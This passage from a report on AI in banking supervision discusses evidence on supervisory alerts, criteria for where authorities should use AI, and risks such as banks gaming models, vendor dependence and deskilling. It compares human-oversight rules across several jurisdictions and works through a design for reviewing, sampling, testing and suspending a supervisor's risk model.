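That is about the size of the real effect. Reported problem loans and the money banks set aside for losses both rose by roughly 20%. Banks also downgraded their riskiest borrowers to ratings closer to those other lenders gave the same firms, which suggests the banks had been understating the risk. They cut credit to borrowers already behind on payments, by 5% relative to other borrowers, and charged them more. Total lending and capital hardly changed. Employment and revenue at the weaker borrowers fell by about 1%.

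Few of the cases concerned loans, so supervisors were mostly not pointing out individual bad loans. Degryse and colleagues conclude that banks became more careful because they learned what the supervisor expected and what it could detect. The effects were larger when experienced supervisors handled the case. Other banks in the same municipality also changed their reporting, which supports the explanation that banks were learning about the supervisor. Their change also means that the comparison group was partly affected, so the estimates may be somewhat too low.

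The banks with cases were larger, less profitable and more thinly capitalised than the rest. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and the results held when the researchers matched similar banks. But an alert occurs because something has changed, and that change could have led to more reported losses anyway.

For a supervisor thinking of buying AI, the more important limit is that the tool monitored every bank in the study. The study measures the combined effect of an alert and a supervisor's response, compared with no response. It doesn't compare supervisors who have the tool with those who don't, and an examiner who spotted the same problem by hand and sent the same email might have had the same effect. Simple rules could also perform all three of the tool's checks. The result is good evidence that early, informal contact from a well-informed supervisor works. AI would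 strengthen that effect if it found more real problems, but if it mainly produced more false alarms, banks might stop taking the emails seriously.

### Six questions about a task

Danielsson and Uthemann propose six criteria for deciding where an authority should use AI, and use them to rate several kinds of work. The table compares their ratings for the failure of a large bank with their ratings for compliance work, applied here to checking a regulatory return (the form on which a bank regularly reports its figures).

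| Criterion | Question | Checking a return | Deciding whether to rescue a large bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Are there enough past cases to learn from? | Ample | Rare |
| Mutability | Do the rules change in response to events? | Very little | Completely |
| Objectives | Is it clear what the decision should achieve? | Clear | Complex |
| Authority | Who can decide? | One person | Several bodies |
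| Responsibility | Can people tell who is to blame for harm? | Mostly | Often not |
| Consequences | How bad is a mistake? | Small | Severe |

AI is well suited to checking banks' returns for inconsistencies. Suppose a bank reports deposits of £8.2 billion in one part of its return and £2.8 billion in another. The two figures ought to match, and the authority has thousands of old returns for the AI to learn from. One analyst can query the figures, and an unnecessary query wastes only a phone call.

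A single mistake may be small, but a blind spot in an AI engine would affect all the returns at once. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that an authority has many human supervisors, of whom perhaps only one gets something wrong, while it may use one AI engine for every decision.

The decision to rescue a bank fails every test of whether a task suits AI. Crises are hard for any model because data are scarce and aims are unclear, and no single official can decide on a rescue. Protecting all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors required the agreement of the boards of two US agencies and of the Treasury secretary, who had to consult the president.

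The failure of a small bank falls in between, with limited data but clear objectives and moderate consequences. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of failure it is before using the criteria. This can be the hardest part, because the answer depends on the state of the economy as well as the bank's size.

A rescue also includes smaller tasks that suit AI better, such as adding up the insured deposits or comparing the cost of selling the bank with that of closing it. If AI also advises on the rest of the rescue, Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that its advice will stay separate from the decision. When officials get one sensible option and one disastrous one from a model, they formally make the choice, but the options offered have in effect determined it.

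The ratings are the two economists' judgements, not test results, and the criteria don't ask whether people would do better.

### Banks that learn to satisfy the tool

A supervisor's model affects the banks it assesses, so they have good reason to study it. Suppose a tool raises an alert when a bank's capital ratio falls by more than 2 percentage points in six months. A bank that knows this and expects to lose 3 points can avoid the alert by recognising half the losses now and half next year.

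Something similar happened before 2008, when some banks that later failed reported capital that showed no sign of trouble under the official rules. Text can be just as misleading. One authority in Prenio's survey was developing a tool to check whether banks' recovery plans, which set out how they would survive severe stress, contain the required elements. A bank could add a well-written paragraph for each element without having a workable plan. This is a realistic worry because language models have already given too many weak IMF reports a passing grade.

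The Brazilian study is somewhat reassuring, because banks changed their lending as well as their reports. But it measures only each bank's response to its first case, and 174 of the 204 lenders had only one. It therefore can't show what banks do after several alerts, when they can start to guess the rules.

Supervisors can make their rules and tests harder to game by keeping some details secret. Brazil's central bank keeps its exact alert rules confidential, and Danielsson and Uthemann suggest keeping some ambiguity in any tests that authorities set for firms' AI. But an honest bank can't fix a weakness if nobody tells it what the weakness is. An authority can reduce this problem by keeping the thresholds secret but explaining its concern once an alert has gone off.

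### Confidential files and outside vendors

Supervisors hold information that would be damaging if it leaked. If depositors learned that a supervisor was about to downgrade their bank, they might withdraw their money and cause the failure the supervisor was trying to prevent.

Yet most authorities depend on outside companies for their AI. In the Cambridge survey, 65% had built internal systems on external models, and 48% used OpenAI's. Prenio found that supervisors widely used public tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, for basic work on documents. Some staff may also use these tools without permission, for example when a report is due and they have no approved tool. Danielsson thinks authorities can't entirely prevent this and need rules for safe use as well as bans.

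An authority can run an open model on its own computers so that its files stay in-house. But this takes equipment and skilled staff, and Gambacorta and colleagues found that authorities using public cloud services were more likely to have AI tools. Authorities can also train a model together through federated learning, in which each trains it on its own data and shares only the resulting weights (the model's numerical settings). Requiring a vendor to keep its data centre in the country helps only to a limited extent, because the company may still design and train the model abroad.

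### Reasons for an appeal

A bank can challenge a supervisor's decision in court, and the supervisor must then explain it. If a supervisor refuses to let someone join a bank's board because they approved the loans that ruined another bank, the candidate can dispute the facts or argue that they don't matter. The candidate could not answer a refusal that cited only a low score from a model.

When an official makes a decision, a court can examine the guidelines separately from how the official applied them. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that an AI system removes this separation, because the same model contains both. Danielsson notes that the explanations a model gives afterwards are partial and often wrong, and that it may be impossible to find out why it made a decision years earlier.

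This affects some tools much more than others. If a flag from Heimdall leads an official to a candidate's undisclosed conviction, the official can cite the conviction without mentioning Heimdall. An official relying on a score that combines hundreds of inputs has no comparable fact to cite. Licensing is especially difficult because, once a bank meets minimum requirements such as capital, the remaining criteria are mostly qualitative. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that this makes it hard to define a right answer for training a model, and may be why few authorities use AI in licensing.

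### Staff who never learn to judge unaided

Looking up rules and reading board minutes is tedious, but it teaches new examiners what a normal bank looks like. If a tool does this work from an examiner's first day, the authority saves time now but may later have fewer people who can spot the tool's mistakes. Danielsson warns that automation can erode junior jobs in risk and operations and so weaken oversight over time.

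None of the surveys here measures whether supervisors are losing skill, but it is a plausible risk. Any loss would appear slowly. An authority that stops giving new recruits whole files to read in 2026 may not notice the effect until the late 2030s, when it needs those recruits to lead inspections. The Brazilian results suggest that alerts would then be less effective, since the same kind of alert had more effect when experienced staff handled it.

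Authorities seem less worried about this than the firms they oversee. In the Cambridge survey, 60% of traditional financial institutions counted the loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting" among their main concerns, compared with 42% of authorities. An authority can preserve the skill by having junior staff assess some banks without the tool and then compare results. This takes some of the time the tool saves, so a manager under pressure will be tempted to cut the exercise.

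### The cost of waiting

An authority that avoids these risks by not using AI takes on other risks. Suppose thirty banks each send 10,000 pages a year, and an examiner reads 40 pages an hour. Reading everything would take 7,500 hours, or more than four years of one person's working time. Without AI, an authority with too few examiners can read only a sample, so it should compare the mistakes an AI tool would make with what its examiners would miss in the pages they don't read.

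Staff who never use AI will also find it harder to question a bank about its own models. S&P Global describes a growing gap in AI adoption between firms and supervisors, and attributes it to data, talent, infrastructure and differences between institutions. Danielsson argues from theory that crises become more likely if authorities don't engage with AI, but nobody has measured this effect.

Supervisors can use AI without handing decisions to it. According to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), the Cambridge report says that regulators must adopt agents that can act without human oversight, to match the systems they supervise. Supervisors do need to understand such agents and be able to test them, but they can run a bank's trading agent through a thousand scenarios and still have a person decide whether the bank may use it. Faster tools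 also would not always have helped in the past. At Silicon Valley Bank, for example, most of the delay came after examiners had spotted the problem.

Speed is a better argument when a run takes hours, because a committee may not be able to meet in time. Danielsson proposes that central banks commit in advance to support that starts automatically, for example when prices fall by a set amount. If firms build their AI systems to take this into account, the systems have no reason to pursue strategies that pay off only after a larger fall. People would choose the trigger in calm conditions, and a simple program could start the support. In terms of the six criteria, this turns part of a rescue into a task with fixed rules and a clear objective. But firms can exploit a known trigger too. A fund that expects the central bank to step in after a 10% fall may borrow more beforehand.

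## Designing human oversight of automated risk assessment

Someone has to check a risk model's output and be able to switch it off, whether the model belongs to a bank or to its supervisor. Authorities in several countries have written rules about who that should be. Most of these rules apply to firms, and some of the most demanding don't take effect until 2027 or later.

### What the rules require

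The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the individual reviewer the most power. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

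The Act counts a system as high-risk if it assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. This doesn't include systems that assess companies. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. Lenders now have until 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and official guidelines were not ready, according to another law firm, COBALT.

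EU data protection law already restricts lending decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lending decision may therefore still count as automated even if a loan officer signs whatever the score implies.

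On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models, with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, and "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who have the standing to get a model changed. Examiners won't criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of models breaks a law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about both.

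The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out its principles for banks' models in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Banks must give a named senior manager overall responsibility for model risk, have their models independently validated, and have procedures for limiting the use of models that perform badly. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that banks and insurers at PRA meetings in late 2025 saw no immediate need for rules specific to AI. These firms aren't neutral, because they would have to pay to comply with any new rules.

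Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, separates the roles most clearly. Under its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, one person or unit owns a model, another reviews it independently of its developers, and a third approves its use. Institutions rate each model's risk partly by how autonomous the model is, and the rating helps determine how closely they monitor the model and what limits they put on it.

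| Who must be able to | EU AI Act | US guidance | UK SS1/23 | Canada's E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the model | The people overseeing it | Its users, and independent experts | Its users, and independent validators | Its users, and independent reviewers |
| Override a result | The person overseeing it, in any single case | The bank, through general adjustments | The bank, through adjustments that someone independent reviews | No rule for single cases |
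| Stop the model | The person overseeing it | The bank | The bank, by limiting its use | The institution, by changing or withdrawing it |
| Answer for it | The developer for its design, the firm for its use | The bank | A named senior manager | The institution, with roles that senior management assigns |

Singapore's rules cover the widest range of technology. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the central bank's guidelines of 7 October apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI. Firms must meet the requirements on oversight by October 2027 and those on each system's life cycle a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are also responsible for AI that an outside company builds or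 runs for them.

An international bank can face very different demands for the same tool, such as a language model that recommends whether to lend to small companies. This model falls outside the American guidance because it is generative, and outside the EU's credit-scoring category because the borrowers are companies. Singapore's guidelines cover it, and Canada's will too. In Britain, banks often rate generative AI as high-risk under SS1/23, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), which record industry members' views, not the Bank's policy. Some members thought these ratings made it hard to keep controls in proportion to the risk.

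### Checking each decision or answering for all of them

Of the four regimes in the table, only the AI Act explicitly lets the person overseeing a system reverse a single result. The others focus on the model as a whole and who is responsible for it. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) also put responsibility first. They argued that checking individual outputs is inadequate and that firms must assign responsibility for the whole process.

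Some automated systems make too many decisions, or make them too quickly, for people to check each one. If a lender's model decides 20,000 applications a day, checking each for five minutes would take 1,667 hours, or about 208 people working eight-hour days without a break. At 30 seconds each, 21 people could do it, but nobody can verify an applicant's income in 30 seconds. A person also can't approve each order from a trading system that places several a second.

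Reviewers would also miss some errors even with unlimited time, because the errors show up only across many cases. Suppose the model predicts that 5% of a group of borrowers will default, when the true figure is 6%. A reviewer who follows 100 of these loans should expect six defaults instead of five, a difference that chance could easily explain. An analyst who follows 20,000 loans expects 1,000 defaults and sees about 1,200. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is

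$$\sqrt{20{,}000\times0.05\times0.95}\approx 31$$

so the extra 200 defaults are more than six standard deviations above the prediction. The analyst can be almost certain that the model is wrong without having read a single file.

One argument for keeping a person in each decision is that aggregate results can hide individual errors. If the model rejects an applicant because the credit bureau confused her with someone of the same name, the total number of defaults won't reveal the mistake, so someone has to read her file. Reviewers can also know things the model doesn't, which is how lenders with Credit2B's slider reduced late payments among obscure customers. Finally, holding someone responsible mostly works after the harm is done. A senior manager can apologise for a wrongly rejected loan and approve it a week later, but a supervisor who wrongly closes a bank can't undo the closure by apologising.

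*BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants told the Bank of England in February that the human in the loop was breaking down as firms used more AI. Their testimony should be discounted somewhat because firms would save money by removing reviewers, but the arithmetic above supports them on volume. In June, members of the Bank's consortium said that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, although it may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more "wargaming", exercises in which staff simulate bad outcomes and see how the system responds.

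*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), suggests human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as health insurance claims. For more autonomous systems, it describes a "human in command" who decides how much the system may do alone and sets its limits. It also describes using AI to monitor other AI and alert people, but insists that firms and individuals remain accountable even then. These practices are not binding, but Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects them to influence supervisors.

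The officials are right about high-volume decisions, but the person named as responsible still needs a way to find errors, and has limited staff hours for it. A supervisor's own model is a good case for working out how to use those hours, because it produces too many assessments for staff to review each one carefully, and a few of them can do great harm.

### A thousand banks every quarter

Suppose a supervisor oversees 1,000 small and mid-sized banks. The largest banks have dedicated teams of examiners. Each quarter, a machine-learning model uses the banks' accounts and documents to estimate each bank's probability of getting into serious trouble within a year. The figures in this example are invented.

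The supervisor should first list the decisions that depend on the score and then sort them by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Can the supervisor undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a bank to explain an odd figure | A wasted phone call | Yes | The model sends the query, and analysts check some of them |
| Leave a bank alone this quarter | A weakness grows unnoticed | Usually, next quarter | The model, with random checks by analysts |
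| Lower a bank's rating or require more capital | The bank lends less | Only partly | An analyst, and a second reader if the analyst overrides the model |
| Withdraw a bank's licence | The bank closes | No | A committee, on evidence other than the score |

The decision to leave a bank alone is easy to overlook because nobody signs anything. It is also by far the model's most common decision, and the one where a mistake can lead to an unexpected failure.

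### A second model that works differently

The supervisor also runs a challenger, a separate model that scores the same banks. The challenger is meant to give a different score when the main model is wrong, so it should use different data and a different method. A logistic regression on capital, funding and loan figures would be enough. The team that built the main model shouldn't run the challenger, since it has a reason to explain away differences between the scores.

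A simpler challenger model may turn out to be the better one. The Financial Stability Board describes a large bank that developed a machine-learning model for its trading business and found that it didn't consistently outperform the simpler model already in use, including on stability. The new model's training data also didn't represent the data it would be used on. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

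### Which banks get a full review

The main model puts 850 banks below a 2% probability of trouble, 110 between 2% and 10%, and 40 above 10%. Analysts review all 40 high-risk banks, because the next step may be a lower rating or a higher capital requirement. They also review the 110 in the middle, where a small error in the score could change the decision.

To find doubtful cases, the supervisor should look for scores near a threshold, missing or unusual data, and disagreement between the two models. Here the challenger model rates 40 of the 850 apparently safe banks among the riskiest, so analysts review those too. A model's stated confidence would be a poor way to find doubtful cases. In the IMF test described earlier, language models were only slightly less confident on the open-ended questions, where they did worse.

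That leaves 810 banks that both models consider safe. Analysts fully review a random 60 of them, because otherwise nobody would learn about mistakes that both models make. If 2% of the 810 banks have a serious weakness that both models have missed, the chance that at least one is in the sample is about

$$1-(1-0.02)^{60}\approx 70\%$$

With a new random sample each quarter, the chance of finding the weakness rises to about 99% over a year, provided the reviewers recognise it when they see it.

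Finding no problems in random reviews is only modestly reassuring. After $n$ clean reviews, the supervisor can be 95% confident that the true share of problem banks is below roughly $3/n$. This limit is 5% after 60 reviews, or about 40 of the 810 banks, and 1.25% after a year's 240 reviews, or about ten banks.

### A view before the score

An analyst starts a review with the bank's file, but without either model's score or the reason for choosing the bank. About a quarter of the 250 files come from the random sample, so the analyst can't assume that something is wrong. The analyst writes down a probability of trouble and the main reasons for it before seeing both models' scores and any explanation, then makes a final assessment.

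This order keeps the analyst's opinion separate from the model's, so that averaging them doesn't count the model twice. The first view also has to be kept from the main model, since language models tend to copy ratings in their inputs.

Most records of overrides can't show whether a reviewer who accepted the model's answer had checked it carefully. Recording the analyst's first view also fills this gap, because the supervisor can then compare the analyst's unaided judgement, the model's score and the final assessment for all 250 banks, not just those where the analyst overrode the model.

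### What it costs

Suppose a full review takes 12 hours, with 10 spent reading the file and forming a first view and 2 spent comparing that view with the scores. An analyst who spends 30 hours a week on reviews has about 375 hours for them in a 12.5-week quarter.

| Work each quarter | Cases | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks with a high score | 40 | 12 | 480 |
| Banks with a score in the middle | 110 | 12 | 1,320 |
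| Banks on which the two models disagree | 40 | 12 | 480 |
| Random sample of the rest | 60 | 12 | 720 |
| Second reader for overrides | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Running the challenger and scoring past overrides | – | – | 255 |
| Total | | | 3,375 |

The work takes nine analysts. A full review of all 1,000 banks would take 12,000 hours, or 32 analysts. If nine analysts tried to cover every bank, they would have less than three and a half hours for each, enough to read a summary but not to look for what it leaves out.

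The total depends heavily on how long a review takes. At 20 hours instead of 12, the supervisor would need between 14 and 15 analysts. In a downturn, the number of banks with middling scores might also rise from 110 to 300, adding 2,280 hours, or about six analysts, when staff are already busy. The supervisor should decide in advance which staff to borrow and which banks can wait. It should not drop the random sample of safe-looking banks first, because a downturn may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and low-risk scores deserve the least trust then.

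### Scoring the overrides

For each review, the supervisor logs both scores, the model version, the analyst's first view, the final assessment, the reasons and the time spent. A year later, someone checks who was right. Bank failures are too rare to provide a useful test, and a supervisor's warning may prevent the failure it predicted. A better measure is how loans already on the books at the time of the review performed over the next few months, since the supervisor's response can't change their performance much. Agarwal and colleagues used this approach to test American examiners' discretion.

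Results build up slowly. Suppose analysts override the model 40 times a quarter, and 60% of the overrides turn out to be right. With only 40 cases, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be 45%, which would mean that the overrides were making the assessments less accurate. After a year and 160 overrides, the range narrows to between 52% and 68%. The supervisor can then be fairly confident that overrides improve accuracy. (One that minds missed failures much more than false alarms could accept a lower rate.)

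For a single analyst with about 20 overrides a year, the margin of error is 21 points, too wide to separate skill from luck. The Financial Stability Board suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions, but a supervisor shouldn't base these on a year of override results. At the Chinese small-business lender described earlier, distrust and fatigue did more harm once defaults counted in officers' evaluations. Colleagues could instead grade how well the analyst's written reasons fit the evidence in the file.

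Planting false scores is a faster way to find out whether analysts notice errors. Each quarter, a colleague could put a false score into ten of the 250 files and record how the analysts respond. If they reject 30 of the 40 false scores over a year, their catch rate is 75%, give or take 13 points. The colleague has to restore the true score before anyone acts on the assessment. The test also measures anchoring directly, because it shows how far analysts move from their first view towards a meaningless number.

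### When to suspend the model

People who have built or bought a model will find reasons to keep it running, so the supervisor should set the conditions for suspending it before it goes into use. Members of the Bank of England's consortium proposed a similar approach for unfamiliar AI systems. Firms would identify the type of failure, the signals that reveal it, and the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and then apply controls chosen in advance.

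The supervisor could, for example, suspend the main model if reviewers find two or more serious weaknesses in the random sample of 60 in a single quarter. If the two models have missed such weaknesses at only 0.5% of the 810 banks (about four), the chance of suspending the main model by mistake is under 4% a quarter, which means it would happen about once in seven years. If they have missed them at 4% of the banks (about 32), the chance of suspension is about 70% in the first quarter and over 90% within two. A threshold of one weakness would catch a bad model sooner, but would also suspend a good one in about one quarter out of four.

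Other conditions don't need statistics. The supervisor could suspend the model if the vendor changes it without notice, or if the share of high-risk banks halves in a quarter and nothing in the economy explains it. It could also suspend the model if the challenger has been more accurate for a full year.

Suspension can be partial, as the FSB also suggests for its "kill switch". The supervisor might first stop the model from clearing banks without review, while still using it to flag problems, and switch it off completely only if the flags are also unreliable. With the model off, the nine analysts could fully review about 280 banks a quarter, which the challenger would choose. They will do this better if they have practised. Someone other than the model's owner should have the authority to suspend it, because the owner has the most to lose from admitting a failure.

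### How well founded each step is

The design draws on a mixture of official guidance, experiments and argument, and the support is stronger for some steps than for others.

| Step | Main basis | What supports it, and what doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sort decisions by harm and reversibility | Rule | OSFI and the Financial Stability Board tie controls to a model's impact. Giving reversibility its own test is reasoning. |
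| Run a challenger | Rule and some evidence | The Financial Stability Board finds comparison most helpful when the other model uses different data or methods. Ross and colleagues found correlated trades among language models. |
| Review doubtful cases | Rule | The Financial Stability Board suggests human intervention when confidence is low. The IMF test is a reason not to rely on stated confidence. |
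| Review a random sample of confident cases | Reasoning | The statistics are standard. The Financial Stability Board recommends spot checks, but only for generative AI. |
| Record a view before seeing the score | Reasoning | Hu and Zhao showed that language models copy ratings, but did not test bank examiners. |
| Log overrides and score them later | Rule and some evidence | The Financial Stability Board recommends tracking overrides. People with feedback did better in Berger and colleagues' review, but no experiment assigned feedback at random. |
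| Set conditions for suspension | Rule | The Financial Stability Board prefers thresholds set in advance. The particular thresholds here are reasoning. |

("Rule" here includes non-binding guidance.) None of this evidence comes from a trial of the whole design. A supervisor could run one by using the design for a random half of its banks and its usual process for the rest, then comparing the number of weaknesses found per hour of work under each.

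### What a firm should be able to show

A bank that uses a model to approve loans usually has a policy on human oversight, a training programme and a chart of responsibilities. These show that the bank intended to oversee the model. The Financial Stability Board considers oversight meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A supervisor can test for each.

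Ability is the easiest to measure. The supervisor can ask for the share of recommendations that staff overrode, and for the model's error rate in a random sample of cases that an independent reviewer has rechecked. Suppose loan officers override 1% of recommendations, and the recheck finds that the model is wrong in 8%. Even if every override was right, the officers caught at most one error in eight. The supervisor needs both figures, because the same 1% override rate could mean that officers caught every error if the model were wrong in only 1% of cases.

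The bank should also compare the model alone, the staff alone, and the two together on the same cases. If the model alone does best, the reviewers are making the decisions worse, and the bank needs to change what they review or give them information the model lacks. This comparison leaves out rejected applicants, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The bank can fill this gap by approving a few borderline applicants at random. If it lends £1,000 to each of 200 such people, and 20% default without repaying anything, it loses £40,000 before counting the interest from the others. The loans should be small, because defaulting also harms the borrowers.

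The best evidence that reviewers have authority is a past case in which a reviewer's objection led the bank to restrict, change or withdraw a model. The American guidance also makes influence a condition of effective challenge. If a bank has run fifty models for five years and no reviewer has got one changed, either the models are exceptionally good or the reviewers lack power. The supervisor can find out which by interviewing the reviewers without their managers present.

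The bank should also run a timed drill to show that it can stop the model. If a model makes 20,000 decisions in an eight-hour day and the bank takes 40 minutes to stop it, the model will make about 1,670 decisions before it stops. The bank needs to be able to find all of these and correct the wrong ones. The drill should include a model that an outside company runs, since the bank may have to telephone the company to stop it.

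To judge reviewers' incentives, the supervisor can ask how many cases they must finish in a day and whether anyone has been penalised for slowing the process down. It can also look for reviewers who approve everything. The Financial Stability Board recommends investigating this pattern when people oversee AI agents. It also recommends investigating overrides so frequent that they suggest the agent is pursuing the wrong goals.

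The supervisor should pick twenty past decisions itself and ask the bank to reconstruct each one, including what the model recommended, what the reviewer saw, how long the reviewer took and why they agreed. The senior manager responsible for the model should be able to explain its main weaknesses and its most recent serious mistake. If the manager can't, the bank has made someone accountable for the model without anyone controlling it.

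How far a supervisor can insist on all this depends on the country. An American examiner can't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, and must show that weak oversight broke a law or made the bank unsafe. A British supervisor can put the same questions to a named senior manager. In either country, a bank that already collects these figures for its own use can answer within days. If it has to start collecting them when the supervisor asks, it has probably been relying on its policy documents.
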